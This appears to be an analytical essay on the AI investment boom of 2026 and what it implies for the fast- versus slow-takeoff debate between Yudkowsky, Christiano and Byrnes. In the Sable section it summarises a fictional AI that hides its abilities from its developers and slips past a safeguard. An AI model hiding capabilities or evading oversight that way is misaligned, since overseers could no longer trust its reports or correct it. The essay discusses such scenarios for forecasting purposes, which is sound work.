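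| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.5 billion | about $10 billion |
| Capital expenditure per dollar of the two laboratories' revenue | about $23 | about $8 |

Spending rose by about $96 billion and revenue by about $22 billion. But revenue grew much faster in percentage terms, so the ratio of spending to revenue fell by about two-thirds in a year. The commenters' description of the boom was therefore more accurate when they wrote it than it is now. With the latest run rates and full-year spending plans, the ratio would be even lower, between five and six.

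All of these ratios are rough. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically counted revenue in different ways, so their sum is approximate. The four companies also build for other customers and for themselves. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the group's $79 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter, and that division also hosts software unrelated to AI. The two laboratories' revenue leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from their own AI products. Adding all cloud revenue wouldn't fix this, because the laboratories pay much of their income to cloud companies and those dollars would be counted twice.

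The biggest problem is that the assets last for years. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all $730 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending had that mix, the assets would depreciate by roughly $85 billion to $115 billion a year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion this year. Anthropic's revenue will reach about $53 billion if its fourth quarter merely matches its October run rate. Together that is $88 billion, about the same as a year's depreciation on the four companies' 2026 purchases.

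That comparison makes the companies' finances look better than the eight-to-one ratio does, and perhaps better than they are. Equipment from earlier years is also wearing out, better chips may make the new equipment obsolete in less than six years, and the laboratories' revenue must also cover electricity and staff. Still, the comparison shows that a ratio of eight to one doesn't mean AI earns an eighth of what it costs.

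### How much of the spending is a bet

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano predicted speculative investment, so that side of the boom doesn't count against him. But the revenue in the trillions that he thought would probably accompany it hasn't appeared.

Most of the money so far has come from businesses that companies built before the boom, such as search, advertising, shopping and software. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, so they could still pay for their data centres with cash from these businesses. But free cash flow was down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at three of the four. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle also issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

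Anthropic's accounts show the same reliance on later growth. The company has committed to about $900 billion of future spending, about 11 times its October run rate, and almost all of it is for computing. It describes investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins's *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (2026)). Its closing share price on the first day of trading valued it at about $1.8 trillion, or about 22 times its run rate, counting all the shares it might have to issue. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030 (Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026)).

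Some of the apparent demand also depends on investment from the suppliers themselves. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing. Nvidia invests in Anthropic and sells it chips. When a supplier buys shares in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, the supplier's revenue rises before any outside customer has paid for AI. This arrangement can make sense for both companies, but the resulting revenue is poor evidence that AI is already useful.

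### Is revenue the wrong measure?

Critics of fast takeoff can reply that revenue misses much of AI's effect. Christiano and Byrnes discussed the possibility that cost is a better guide, because a company that uses its own AI has costs but no sales. Anthropic, for example, says that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and nobody pays Anthropic for that work. In 2021, while trying to agree with Christiano on a bet about the coding model Codex, Yudkowsky said that companies competing to sell similar AI may earn much less than the value it produces. OpenAI's recent price cuts fit this description.

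So revenue probably understates AI's impact. But spending is a worse measure for this argument, since a company that builds a data centre for a model nobody wants has spent just as much as one whose model succeeds. At the four large companies, most of the money being spent comes from older businesses, some of which AI helps to run.

Revenue growth is a better reply. In 2021, Christiano guessed that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million give $320 million a year. Anthropic, which owes much of its growth to its coding tool Claude Code, now takes in that much from all its products in about two days. Useful AI did arrive well before AGI, as Christiano's view requires, but revenue has risen much faster than he guessed.

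The growth in AI revenue may also reflect less economic change than it seems to. Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI revenue could get up to a few hundred billion dollars a year "pretty seamlessly" as companies redirected their existing research budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $131 billion is below that. A customer who moves money from programmers' tools or salaries to Claude raises AI revenue immediately, but output rises only if the customer then produces more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has also slowed, from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

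The other reply is that investors seem to care about what AI has already shown it can earn. When the large companies reported their results in late October, Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after revenue from its Azure cloud service grew 48%. Amazon's fell about 7% and Alphabet's almost 13%, despite strong cloud growth at both (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors were worried about Alphabet's slowing search business and both companies' spending.

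Investors have also treated the two laboratories very differently. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and raised $81.3 billion in its listing. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion excluding share-based pay, or about $13.5 billion including it. By December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, down from the $30 billion it first sought, and one investor told the Financial Times that the air had gone out of the bubble (reported in ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה*, 2026).

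This is fair evidence that people consider results when they choose between companies, but results explain the total much less well. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By early November, some were considering $1.1 trillion, even though its revenue had risen throughout. A valuation that can move so far in a month depends mainly on what people expect AI to become.

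### How suddenly the money arrived

Christiano's 2021 concession to Yudkowsky was about a year in which research spending reaches $1 trillion, ten times the total spent in all earlier years. Competitors would then have no time to find the easy improvements before somebody found a decisive one.

Research spending is different from capital expenditure, and nobody publishes a reliable worldwide total for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic's total costs give a rough upper limit on what those two companies spend on research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and operating loss, which imply costs of about $21 billion. Anthropic's were about $17.5 billion. Together they were spending at a rate of about $154 billion a year, including the cost of running models for customers, sales and administration. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese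 laboratories clearly don't spend the nearly $850 billion a year on research that would bring the total to $1 trillion.

Christiano estimated that the field spent about $10 billion on AI research in 2021. If half of OpenAI and Anthropic's costs were research, those two companies alone would now be spending nearly eight times that amount. An eightfold rise over five years is about 50% a year, which is fast for an industry but far smaller than the leap he described.

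Capital expenditure is a looser comparison, though Christiano did include new computing clusters when he predicted trillions of dollars of spending. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime total at over $2 trillion by September 2026, including about $1.5 trillion spent before 2026. Their plans for 2026 therefore come to about half of their earlier total, not ten times as much, so the boom doesn't meet the condition for Christiano's concession even by this broader measure.

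The same companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they are spending more in 2026 than in the previous two years combined. Much of the computing power that AI researchers now use is less than two years old. Christiano's mechanism requires people to spend heavily for long enough to use up the easy gains, and they have had the money for less time than one might infer from the totals.

### What would favour each side

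Output is the hardest of the three measures to explain away, but the boom can raise it directly. Building a data centre counts as investment in national accounts even if nobody ever uses it. The four companies' spending will rise by about $320 billion in 2026, or roughly 1% of US output. Some of this is spent abroad or on imported chips, so the direct effect on US growth is smaller. Construction alone could therefore slightly raise US growth for the year.

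Ten per cent growth in world output would be much harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would regard such growth as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted if it clearly came from AI becoming ubiquitous, and not from recovery after a pandemic. Revenue in the trillions would also support Christiano's prediction, particularly if laboratories were paying for new computing out of their earnings.

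Very fast revenue growth is more ambiguous, because it can produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test. Suppose AI now accounts for about 0.1% of world output, roughly the two laboratories' combined run rate, and everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI output is about as large as the rest. World output has by then slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is narrowly slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only about half as large as the rest. World output has by then risen by only about two-thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

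The dividing line is growth of about 3.2 times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while OpenAI hopes to triple its own in 2027. Revenue isn't the same as AI's contribution to output, and no industry grows at a constant rate for long. But not all fast revenue growth supports slow takeoff. The strongest evidence for that view would be revenue that doubles or triples each year, with growth in world output passing 10% on the way.

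Even if AI output tripled every year, world economic growth would take about three years to reach 10%, and AI output would take more than six years to match that of the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky's side wins the argument if somebody builds AGI before growth speeds up, while AI spending is in the trillions, AI revenue is in the hundreds of billions and world output is still growing at about 3%. Christiano himself says that a sudden tenfold jump in research spending would also favour Yudkowsky.

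Spending could also collapse because revenue disappoints. This would count against the idea that profitable AI comes steadily before AGI, but it wouldn't show that a jump was coming. However, fewer companies could then pay for frontier research, and Christiano's argument relies on there being many. If progress later resumed, one well-funded project could get ahead more easily than it could today.

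## A jump from a method outside the main line of investment

Heavy spending can make progress gradual only in the areas that receive the money. In his first conversation with Christiano, in September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that new technologies very often appear as unprecedented prototypes in the middle of big fields, because the best thing to fund wasn't the thing everyone was competing over. On this account, total spending matters less than how thoroughly investors cover the possible approaches. When several groups are trying nearly the same thing, the first to succeed will have rivals close behind, but a group working alone on a method can go from nothing to a working prototype without anyone having built a slightly worse version.

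He gave two examples, the Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile. When the Wright brothers built the Flyer, people were already spending a great deal on travelling machines, but very little on anything like the Flyer. The brothers did build earlier prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. The first atomic pile, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago, was a tiny part of all military research, and its closest predecessor was the same pile an hour earlier, when it was almost finished.

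The pile is a better example for him than the Flyer. Christiano's answer about the Flyer, that it had to become much better before it mattered, still seems right, whereas the bomb followed the pile in less than three years. By then, however, a government was deliberately funding the work at great expense, so the pile supports the idea of a sudden jump better than the idea that nobody with money was paying attention.

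### Secrets

The next afternoon Yudkowsky restated the argument using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but that few know yet. Thiel thinks people won't try to innovate unless they believe that secrets exist, and he partly blames the loss of that belief for slow progress in physical technology.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's essay describes a future in which AGI involves no secrets. In that future, nobody can spend $1 billion on computing for the crucial path before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. This requires many powerful organisations to know which path leads to AGI and how profitable it will be, to be able to act on that knowledge, and to have done so as soon as it was worthwhile. Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world like that, where vaccine factories stood ready before Covid because somebody had calculated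 their value in a pandemic, whereas the real world had no such factories.

This is a good criticism of anyone who thinks investors miss nothing, but Christiano's argument allows them to miss many opportunities, as long as the resulting jump is worth only a year or two of progress. He also doubted that the crucial technology could go unnoticed. A method good enough at general problem-solving to be dangerous should also improve some existing uses of machine learning, which would give the people working on them a reason to look for it. For Yudkowsky's story to work, the method would have to have almost no value until it became extremely valuable, or be so hard to find that its value wouldn't lead anyone to it sooner.

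### AlphaGo

Much of the disagreement about neglected paths was about AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were then putting billions into better software, and that several small groups were building game-playing programs for prestige. But he said no other team of about 15 people with access to a corporation's specialised AI chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He also said that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in computer Go.

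Christiano thought DeepMind could make so much progress because people had invested extremely little in playing Go, and that the billions spent on other software were irrelevant. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, one of the earlier programs, before a large laboratory took up the problem. In his view, a jump of that kind is ruled out once a field has passed the stage where one person can set the record, even if investment hasn't reached trillions of dollars.

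They also argued about how big the jump was. Christiano first measured it in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player starts with as a handicap. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached a strong amateur level by 2012. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better about four years later, roughly on trend. DeepMind's best later system, which Christiano called AlphaZero, gained about eight more. He estimated that this was seven to ten stones ahead of trend, attributed about three of them to greater computing power, and suggested that DeepMind was perhaps six years early.

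Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen to measure in stones after the fact because it made the history look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo, the usual rating scale for competitive games. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and a bit more because systems that train against themselves tend to get inflated ratings, which left it seven to nine years ahead. In a later note he settled on about ten, and said he had understated how much of the gain came on the way up to Lee Sedol's level.

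Christiano's estimate rose from about six years to ten when he used the measure Yudkowsky preferred. Ten years is a large jump, and it came from a company with far more money than the people who had worked on the problem before. Both men could accept this. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky must be assuming that people won't work on gaining a decisive advantage through AI, rather than that many will and one of them will have a cleverer idea.

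That criticism has become stronger since 2021. Several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build AGI, so it isn't a neglected goal, as Go was when DeepMind took it up. AlphaGo shows what can happen when a *goal* is neglected, but Yudkowsky needs an example of a neglected *method* for reaching a goal that many well-funded groups are already pursuing. Chess might be a better test, since people had worked on it much harder. Yudkowsky couldn't remember anyone being surprised by a break in the chess trend, which fits Christiano's view, but Christiano said he didn't know how much neural networks had added to chess ratings either.

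### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, specifies the overlooked method, which Yudkowsky never did. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, says Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous and the real threat to come from "brain-like AGI". *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives his reasons for expecting brain-like AGI to produce a very sharp takeoff in a world that has spent its money on other methods.

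Byrnes uses "language model" broadly, to include models that handle images, use tools or go through further training after they have learned from text. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can. But he doesn't think language models ever will, because nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities quickly but limits them to what people already know. In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, he said more specifically that he thought language models were good at recombining concepts that people had already invented, but could invent new ones and build on them only a little. If they kept trying to do this, he expected them to go wrong.

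Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm is the one the human brain runs, particularly in the cortex, its folded outer layer. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, which starts out random and learns from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, yet that one design let humans invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had selected it for. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but simulations based on them have so far produced only toy results.

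An AI with this core wouldn't need engineers or other AIs to adapt it to each new job. His example is a person learning to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot, which an ordinary brain can do within hours, without a research project first. He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language despite having no grammatical language around them. A language model trained on data with no grammatical language in it would not create one.

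He thinks one gaming graphics card could both train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed, though he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². He bases it on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. A commenter on the essay estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, 15 times his figure. If that is right, the new algorithm would have to learn more efficiently than people do, although estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough.

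Commenters also challenged the hardware claim. One argued that a graphics card can't move data fast enough to match the brain's connections, and cited an unchecked estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that 5,000 cards would be needed. Even if that estimate were correct, it would matter less than it seems to, because plenty of organisations could obtain that many cards. The cluster wouldn't fit in a basement, but it would be small next to the data centres that companies are building.

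### From obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes expects most of the work to happen before anyone outside the field notices. He guesses that superintelligence would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research after the new method first does something impressive that clearly points towards AGI. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, describes millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes expects them to be at most two years apart. At the low end, a single training run might reach both in the same week.

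He uses AlphaZero as a comparison. It had no human games to copy and started from random play. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well past that level took very little more. He thinks the same would apply to an AI that learns about the world for itself, because anything that could stop it on the way to superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. His takeoff doesn't need AI to improve itself. Self-improvement might shorten the last part, but he thinks the important jump would already have happened.

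In his account, investors have no role in the discovery. Progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. They don't need huge data centres, so they have little reason to rush out a product and raise money. Preparing the current version for customers is also a poor use of an engineer's time, since the next version will be so much better. He thinks superintelligence may well appear before its developers have finished testing, in a world with cheaper and better language models but nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling of output.

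The boom still affects Byrnes's scenario in two ways, and both make the jump worse. First, companies are installing huge numbers of chips, and he expects there to be enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the new method arrives. A small group could discover something on ten chips and have vast amounts of hardware to expand onto. Second, in his view, language models raise the standard for a new method, which won't attract much attention or money until it does something they can't. The better they become, the closer the new method will be to superintelligence when investors first care about it.

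### Do rich fields search the side paths?

Byrnes accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential, though he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He makes a better comparison with mathematics, where a short solution can still take a very long time to find. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. Neither he nor anyone else knows whether billions of dollars would have produced a proof by now. The comparison explains how a simple algorithm could remain undiscovered in a well-funded field, but it doesn't show that such an algorithm is likely to exist.

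Researchers have looked at alternatives to the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* lists several, including Mamba and RWKV, that perform about as well but not much better. The commenter takes this as a sign that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The commenter also thinks machine learning may already have found much of what the cortex does, without anyone recognising it. This argument seriously challenges the claim that something big is missing. It is weaker evidence that companies have searched widely, because those designs are mostly different ways of building a language model, while Byrnes is proposing a different way of learning.

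The boom also helps people who ignore language models. The commenter who estimated a lifetime's worth of brain computing put its cost at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Far more people can try strange ideas at that scale than could a decade ago. Even if progress in language models fizzled out, the commenter would give AGI about a 20% chance within ten years. The commenter was replying to someone who saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. After hearing the 20% figure, that person wasn't sure they disagreed. Cheaper experiments make a discovery more likely without making it gradual. If Byrnes is right about the final stretch, having a thousand groups look for the algorithm would mainly make the discovery happen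 sooner.

Data centres can run more than language models, though, which raises a harder objection. The commenter mentioned in the first section expects somebody to run an early, inefficient version of the new method on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can run the finished one on a gaming card. If Byrnes's estimate is right, a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a version 5,000 times less efficient than the one he describes. Byrnes argues that anyone who predicts a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he can't think of one. The commenter names efficiency, because the early AI would need perhaps a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and the algorithmic work to remove that handicap would take a while.

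The AlphaZero comparison depends on the same point. The commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans took about 30 to 300 times as much computing. Somebody could supply 300 times as much in an afternoon if the first human-level AI ran on one gaming card, but nobody could if it already filled the largest data centre in the world. So a takeoff is sharper if the algorithm becomes efficient before anybody tries it at scale. The boom makes this less likely because so much hardware is available to anyone with a promising idea.

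Language models have become much cheaper to train to a given standard, apparently through many small improvements over several years, and critics expect any successor to need a similar period. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls this account somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes the gradual progress to language models' dependence on data and computing power, which he says brain-like AGI wouldn't share. In the comments he says that he stands by the essay. If he is right, critics can't use language models as a precedent for brain-like AGI, but he still hasn't shown that it would avoid a similar period of gradual improvement.

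### Would a new method arrive as a modest gain?

Even a very different method could reach the market as an ordinary improvement. Christiano said in 2021 that a new competitor that is improving faster than everyone else can produce a giant win, but only if people first adopt it when it is already far ahead. He was betting that they would start using it while it was still slightly worse than what it replaced. Yudkowsky asked him whether the arrival of the transformer had made the graphs of AI performance jump. Christiano said it had not really, compared with the gains researchers were getting from bigger models, though he knew of few good graphs. Yudkowsky answered that a decisive method might also look unremarkable on the usual tasks, and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

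The first commenter thinks developers would combine an early brain-like system with language models, or train it on large amounts of human writing, and so get useful results sooner and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes replies that imitation would get in the way of learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means, and a module that made her repeat it in similar situations wouldn't help her learn. He also doubts that developers could take useful parts from the brain and attach them to language models. He says that the cortex does the important work and that AI researchers already know about the other parts that would help. This is plausible, but the commenter was asking whether engineers, who have every reason to try, could get any early benefit from human data.

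Another objection is that natural selection builds things step by step, so if the brain depends on, say, 20 separate innovations, each should have been useful when it appeared. AI developers might therefore find a few of them, build a weak AGI, and then take years to find the rest. A different commenter replied that copying needn't follow the order of invention. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes himself answers that a system missing essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't, so it wouldn't yet count as impressive.

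I think his argument is the stronger one. Each evolutionary step helped some ancestral animal, but that doesn't imply that an incomplete copy of a brain would be worth paying for when good language models are available. An algorithm that learned as well as a rat would be a remarkable scientific result but might earn almost nothing.

His analogy with Go helps his case less. In reply to the first commenter, he compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. The commenter pointed out that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That could still be a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't begin in a basement or take the world by surprise.

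### Language models since the essay

In the essay, Byrnes declined to argue that language models can't reach superintelligence. He said he could be wrong and that people would find out quite soon. Results in mathematics and research since then bear on this question. The proof of a new theorem isn't in the human text that a model learned from, so a language model that finds one has gone beyond existing human knowledge, at least in that instance, and the ceiling Byrnes describes can't be strict.

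He can partly accommodate this, since he had already allowed that language models could produce new ideas a little. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training by trial and error, because a computer can often check whether an answer or a proof is right. A business plan has no similar check, and the results of founding a company arrive years later. The better test of his view is whether a model can keep discovering things, build on its own discoveries, and stay on course for months in a subject where nobody can quickly tell it whether it is right. Each success in research that takes longer and is harder to check should count against his view much more than a collection of short, checkable successes.

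Byrnes's prediction about research tools looks weaker. He expected language models to remain tools like search engines and programming libraries, which make researchers more productive without doing the research. By Anthropic's account, Claude already writes most of the company's code, which is a larger share of a laboratory's work than any search engine has done. Writing code is only part of research, though, and people may still choose what to try.

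He also says that he wouldn't much care if language models discovered the new method by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone working on how to make brain-like AGI safe, but who discovers the method matters a lot to the argument about investment. If language models discover it, the boom paid for the discovery and the companies that own the models will probably be the first to know, so the jump would no longer come from outside the main line of investment, even though the method did.

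How long the search takes also matters. In June 2025 he guessed that the new method was probably five to 25 years away. Language models will have had little time to transform the economy if it arrives in 2030, whatever they are capable of. But if it takes until 2050, his fast takeoff requires them to level off and stay there for decades while companies with enormous budgets try to improve them.

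## A jump inside a well-funded laboratory

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept that it might start inside one of the companies that the boom has made rich. Such a company could find the overlooked method and would already own the chips to run it on, so investors would have paid for the jump. Yudkowsky sketched this possibility in 2021, when he imagined somebody putting together the pieces of a general intelligence and finding that it got better with more chips. He pointed out that nobody can make a working human brain a hundred times larger, but the builders of a working AI could run it on a hundred times as many chips.

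### From a trial run to the whole cluster

Researchers at a laboratory try new ideas on a small share of its chips, because most ideas fail and the other chips are training the next model or serving customers. If an idea works, and works better with more compute, managers can move chips from other projects and give it ten or a hundred times as much compute within weeks. They don't have to raise money, order hardware or build a data centre, which are the slow parts of an ordinary expansion.

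For example, a laboratory might train its flagship model for a month on its whole cluster using the usual method, while a few researchers try a new method for a month on 1% as many chips. At that scale the two methods perform equally well, but the new one gains more from extra compute. Each tenfold increase in compute improves it as much as a roughly 32-fold increase would improve the old method. The laboratory then runs the new method on the whole cluster for a month, using 100 times the compute of the trial. The result is as good as the old method would achieve with 1,000 times the trial's compute, which is ten times what the flagship used.

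Training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as many operations as training GPT-3, according to the figures in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The two models were less than three years apart, so a tenfold increase took about a year and a half at that rate. The laboratory in the example makes the equivalent gain in a month.

If the laboratory had run a trial of the same size, its gain over the flagship would have been about threefold with a tenth as many chips and about 32-fold with ten times as many. So more money enlarges the jump, as long as the new method scales better. A method that was three times as efficient at every size would give only a threefold gain, however many chips the laboratory owned. The hundredfold increase over the trial wouldn't add to that gain, because the flagship had already used the whole cluster.

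The example is also a problem for Christiano's argument that somebody will profit from a slightly worse system first. If the laboratory cautiously moved a tenth of its chips to the new method for a month, the resulting system would be worse than its flagship, so the laboratory would have nothing new to sell. The intermediate system would exist but would be obsolete a few weeks later.

The researchers should see the jump coming, though. At a tenth of the trial's compute, the new method would have looked about a third as efficient as the old one, and at a hundredth, about a tenth as efficient. Anyone who plotted those results would see it catching up. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and compute, had held over eight or nine factors of ten. This made him fairly confident about the next couple, and going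 from a hundredth of the trial's compute to all of it spans two. But he noted that the experiments behind those laws had kept the model's architecture fixed, so a new method would start with a much shorter record.

The chips also have to suit the method. In *Hardware Hedging*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks existing hardware would keep its value after a breakthrough in search that could make models much more intelligent as soon as they got more compute. But he warns that training could instead become highly serial, with each step waiting for the one before. Owning hundreds of thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) would then help much less. Many scientific problems are serial in this way, which is why scientific computing long neglected GPUs.

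### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable with a method nobody has used before, so nobody knows what it will be able to do. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the passages about Sable's design. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and mostly reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. It also follows what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", which means it performs better the more machines it runs on at once.

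Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems and runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, during which it produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. On 1% of the GPUs, the same amount of thinking would take 67 days. The extra compute in this story goes into running the AI, whereas in the example above it went into training, but in both cases somebody commits a huge existing cluster to an untested system.

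Sable keeps secrets from Galvanic, so the story doesn't require the company to keep any of its own. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract unwanted attention. An outside test would miss the jump in Sable's abilities for the same reason. The company's safeguards all worked on earlier models, but one fails when Sable's thinking changes into a form that the safeguard wasn't built to recognise.

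The story doesn't need Galvanic to have a long lead either. In "Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?", an online note to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if three responsible companies decline to build a superintelligence, a fourth will build it anyway. On this view, close rivals are part of the danger because they make it harder for any one company to wait.

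The Sable scenario depends less on a discontinuity than one might expect. AI in Context removed the parallel scaling law and the reasoning in numbers from its video, and had Sable run as many separate copies, because the video's makers thought more capable versions of existing models might be dangerous enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also kept their AI relatively unintelligent for as long as they could, partly because a story about a much smarter one would have been harder to write. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that they offer the scenario only as an example of how a disaster might happen. The scenario shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it gives no reason to think a parallel scaling law exists.

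"Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that Galvanic's carelessness is one of the weakest points in the story. The company could have chosen not to wire together so many GPUs. But the text argues that real companies would be even more careless, because they already scale up their models without knowing where the dangerous thresholds are. A rich laboratory can therefore make the jump larger, but it can also decide not to make it. A hobbyist with the same method might never face a comparable decision.

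### OpenBrain

In AI Futures Project's scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, while the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has access to nearly all of China's 10%. DeepCent is then only two months behind, largely because Chinese spies stole the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February.

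OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and by December has a system that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That is a fast takeoff by any ordinary standard, and it happens without anything close to a four-year doubling of economic output first. OpenBrain's 2026 revenue is $35 billion, close to what OpenAI's real projections imply for that year.

But OpenBrain's path is much smoother than Sable's, and no single discovery takes its AI from human level to superintelligence. AI 2027 compares the company's rate of algorithmic progress with what its human researchers could manage without AI. Progress is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times in January 2027, ten times in June and fifty times in September. Two breakthroughs in March, in how the AI remembers and how it learns from its own best work, fully automate coding, but they raise the speed only from three times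 to four because research needs more than coding.

OpenBrain doesn't make the move in the worked example either. Its compute keeps growing at the normal rate, and in June 2027 it decides to keep improving its existing model rather than start new giant training runs. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, attributes the explosion mainly to using compute more efficiently. Whether AI research can speed itself up this way is a separate question from whether a laboratory can concentrate its chips on one discovery. Money matters in this scenario mostly because it gives OpenBrain a head start and many chips to run AI researchers on.

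In AI 2027, White House officials draw up a contingency plan to use emergency powers to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. This is the closest the scenario comes to a sudden concentration of compute. The increase would be 2.5-fold, far less than a hundredfold, but no company could buy that much compute at short notice.

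Secrecy matters more here than in the book. OpenBrain finishes an early version of its Agent-2 model in January 2027 and doesn't release it. Only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 in-house, but releases a smaller, cheaper version in July. The public learns about Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, only when somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in October.

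The authors chose 2027 as the most likely single year, but the dates have slipped since publication. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did. A later start gives weaker AI more time to affect the economy, but doesn't by itself slow the takeoff once it begins.

### Rivals with the same chips

Christiano's side can reply that several companies now have budgets like OpenBrain's, hire from the same small group of researchers, and try many of the same ideas. Each new model should therefore be only slightly better than the last, and whoever is ahead should soon lose the lead.

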